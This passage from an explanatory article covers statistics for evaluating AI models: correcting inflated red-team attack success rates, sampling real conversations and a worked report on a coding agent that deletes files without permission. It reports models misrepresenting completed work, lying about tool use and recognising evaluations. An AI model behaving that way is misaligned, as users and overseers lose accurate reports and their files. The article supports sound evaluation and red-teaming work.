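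Oikarinen's team then compared five labelling methods on 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers. Linear Explanations, the only method designed to fit the whole range of activations, had the highest average correlation, at 0.21. CLIP-Dissect had 0.15 and INVERT 0.13. Two newer methods that use language models, MAIA and DnD, had 0.11 and 0.10. The team attributes MAIA and DnD's low scores partly to their focus on the images that activate a neuron most strongly, which made their labels too specific.

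The winner had an advantage because this version of Linear Explanations relies on SigLIP, as did the prior probabilities used to interpret the votes. When the researchers used the same prior for every image, its lead over CLIP-Dissect was no longer statistically significant on either classifier, but its lead over the two methods that use language models was still significant on both. Even the best average correlation was only 0.21, and a correlation of that size accounts for less than 5% of the variation in a neuron's activation.

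The study covered only late layers of image classifiers. The researchers suspect that labels based on top images would work better for sparse autoencoder features, but Paulo and colleagues found that such labels also fit the rest of a feature's range poorly.

### Measuring the winners again

Weights correct for how a tester chose the cases, but not for the luck that made some cases score as extreme. Suppose a red team tries 1,000 prompts ten times each, and every prompt has a 5% chance of working on each try. About 12 prompts will work at least three times by luck, and the most successful will probably work four times or more. If it works four times, reporting a 40% success rate for that prompt would overstate the risk eightfold.

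Trying the top 20 prompts another 100 times each would add only 2,000 tries to the original 10,000 and bring the estimates back to about 5%. The red team should calculate these estimates from the new tries alone. It also needs a second judge if the first one makes the same mistakes every time.

New measurements are harder to get when a benchmark has a fixed number of tasks. Choosing a winner on half of the tasks and measuring it on the other half makes the chance error in each half about 1.4 times as large as with the full set. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes fuller use of the same tasks by splitting them many times. Its method starts with a fixed shortlist of prompts from a finished search and a set of questions that the search did not use. In each split, it uses some of the questions to weight the shortlisted prompts and the others to score them,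 then averages the results over all the splits.

Repeating this for several search budgets and plotting performance against budget shows how much further searching helps. In tests with 11 open models, this procedure sometimes changed the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt beat the default.

However, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate can differ from the performance of the prompt that the search returns. In the main experiments, they weighted each prompt in proportion to e^score, with scores between 0 and 1. If there were only two prompts, scoring 0.8 and 0.7, their weights would be 52.5% and 47.5%. The estimate is therefore close to the average of the shortlist rather than the performance of the best prompt. A developer who plans to use only the best prompt needs a rule that favours it much more strongly.

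If fresh data is unavailable, a tester can use Smith and Winkler's remedy and shrink the selected score, here towards the average m of all the candidates:

adjusted score = m + B × (score − m), where B = 1 − (variance due to noise)/(variance of the observed scores).

Suppose a red team tests 50 attack prompts on 100 goals each, and their success rates average 50%. Chance alone would give the rates a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. If the observed standard deviation is also 5, B is 0, and the estimate for a top prompt that scored 61% shrinks to 50%. If the observed standard deviation is 10, B is 0.75, and the estimate for a top prompt that scored 70% shrinks to 65%.

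Shrinkage assumes that the candidates are of the same general kind. If 49 prompts are variations on one idea and the top-scoring prompt exploits a different flaw, shrinking its score towards theirs understates the danger. Estimating its score from fresh tries avoids this problem.

Xu and colleagues instead estimate the inflation by resampling a benchmark's tasks, then subtract it. When they tested this correction by splitting each benchmark in half, it cut the winner's average error from 2.38 percentage points to 0.73. In simulated rankings, where they knew the true scores, it cut the winner's average overstatement from 1.41 points to 0.21. The typical error of a single corrected score fell much less, from 1.97 points to 1.55, because the correction removes bias but not noise. Xu and colleagues warn that the correction can also be too large when the true differences between models are about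 as large as the noise.

The same resampling shows how uncertain the ranking is. Two entries shared first place on SWE-bench Verified, but they came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the entry below them came first in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues put 13 of the 173 entries in the top tier.

### Random samples of real use

All these methods need a definition of ordinary use, and AI companies can take one from their own records. In OpenAI's study on forecasting misbehaviour before release, Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For every 100,000 answers GPT-5.4 gave in real use, a grading model flagged 322 for fabricated facts, 259 for misrepresenting completed work and 207 for lying about tool use.

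Williams's team also compared real use with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The table gives GPT-5.4's failure rates for five kinds of disallowed content.

| Content | Challenging prompts | Real use, per 100,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
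| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |

No single factor converts one column to the other. The rate on challenging prompts is about 1,200 times the real rate for violence and 61 times for sexual content. For non-violent wrongdoing, the challenging prompts produced no failures, although some occurred in real use.

The challenging prompts also predicted changes between models poorly. In 13 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The challenging prompts predicted the direction correctly in 7 of these cases, while new answers to a random sample of real conversations did so in 12. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, for example, failures involving violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the challenging prompts but fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 answers in real use.

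Tests built from real conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from each kind of conventional test as evaluations. It labelled only 5.1% of transcripts as evaluations when a model had written new responses in real conversations, close to the 5.4% for unaltered conversations.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) rated 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. It used Clio, an Anthropic tool that analyses conversations without showing researchers the raw text. Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 had severe potential to distort beliefs, and about one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user. The ratings mostly measure potential harm, because a transcript seldom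 shows what the user did next.

The same study shows why random sampling matters. Sharma and colleagues looked for trends in conversations on which users had left feedback, and found that the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. But users decide when to leave feedback, so the rise could reflect a change in who left it. Conversations with this potential also got more positive ratings than average, so a company that examined only the conversations its users disliked would tend to miss them.

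Outside researchers rarely have access to such records. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute by having new models answer 100,000 conversations from WildChat. Their predicted rates of misbehaviour were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. OpenAI points out that people who volunteer their conversations may leave out sensitive ones, and that the way people use AI has changed since the WildChat conversations were collected.

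### What random samples of real use miss

A random sample contains few attackers and easily misses rare accidents. Suppose a service handles a billion conversations a month and its developer examines a random million of them. An attacker who makes 200 attempts that month has only an 18% chance of appearing in the sample.

Companies can search for informative conversations instead. OpenAI has models look for conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and reports that these are about twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour. This search helps reviewers find examples but would barely improve an estimate of the overall rate. If the user's mood worsened in a tenth of conversations, and those were twice as likely as the others to contain a violation, the best stratified sample would reduce the variance of the estimate by only about 1%. If they were 100 times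 as likely, it would reduce the variance by two-thirds.

Past conversations also reveal little about how a model will use new abilities. Users don't ask a model to move money if it can't operate a bank account, so having a more capable model answer their old prompts won't show how it handles such requests.

Some use never enters the sample. Besides business accounts, Williams's team excluded temporary chats, software that calls the model directly, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. If the excluded conversations were a fifth of the total and had ten times the failure rate of the rest, the overall rate would be 2.8 times the measured one. The gap is even larger for developers of open models, because people can run those models on their own computers without the developer receiving any record.

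As in red teaming, the grader's false alarms inflate the results, and privacy rules may prevent anyone from reading the flagged answers to find the false alarms and remove them. If one answer in 100,000 is bad and the grader wrongly flags one in 10,000 good answers, the measured rate of bad answers will be about 11 times the true rate.

### An example of a full report

Suppose a developer wants to know how often its coding agent deletes files without permission. In its report, the developer first defines the population as all coding tasks users submitted in October, except those from business accounts and users who had opted out of data sharing.

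A filter flagged the 1% of tasks that involved moving or tidying files. The developer drew 500 flagged and 500 unflagged tasks at random and ran each one 100 times on copies of the files. Of the flagged tasks, 100 each led to a deletion in 10 of their 100 runs. Of the unflagged tasks, five each led to a deletion in one run.

The unbiased formula for pass@k turns these counts into the chance of at least one deletion in k runs of the same task. The last column is the average of the two groups, weighted by 1% and 99%.

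| Runs per task (k) | Flagged tasks | Unflagged tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 13.4% | 0.1% | 0.23% |
| 100 | 20% | 1% | 1.2% |

Averaging the two groups without weights would give a rate of 1% for a single run, more than 30 times too high. The table also shows that the main source of risk depends on k, since flagged tasks account for about two-thirds of the risk in one run but only a sixth in 100 runs. The 1% figure for unflagged tasks comes from just five tasks, so the developer reports its 95% confidence interval, 0.4% to 2.3%.

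The developer also looked for the most dangerous wording of one task. An automated attacker wrote 10,000 versions, and the developer ran each ten times and kept the one with the most deletions. That version led to a deletion in 9 of 10 runs during the search but in only 124 of 200 new runs. The report therefore gives 62%, not 90%, as the deletion rate for the worst version found among 10,000.

To show the effect of search effort, the developer also picked the worst of the first 100 versions and the worst of the first 1,000, and measured both on fresh runs. The two versions had deletion rates of 8% and 31%. The rate was still rising steeply when the search ended, so a longer search would probably find a version with a rate above 62%. A second team that had tried only 1,000 versions of the same task could compare its result with the 31%.
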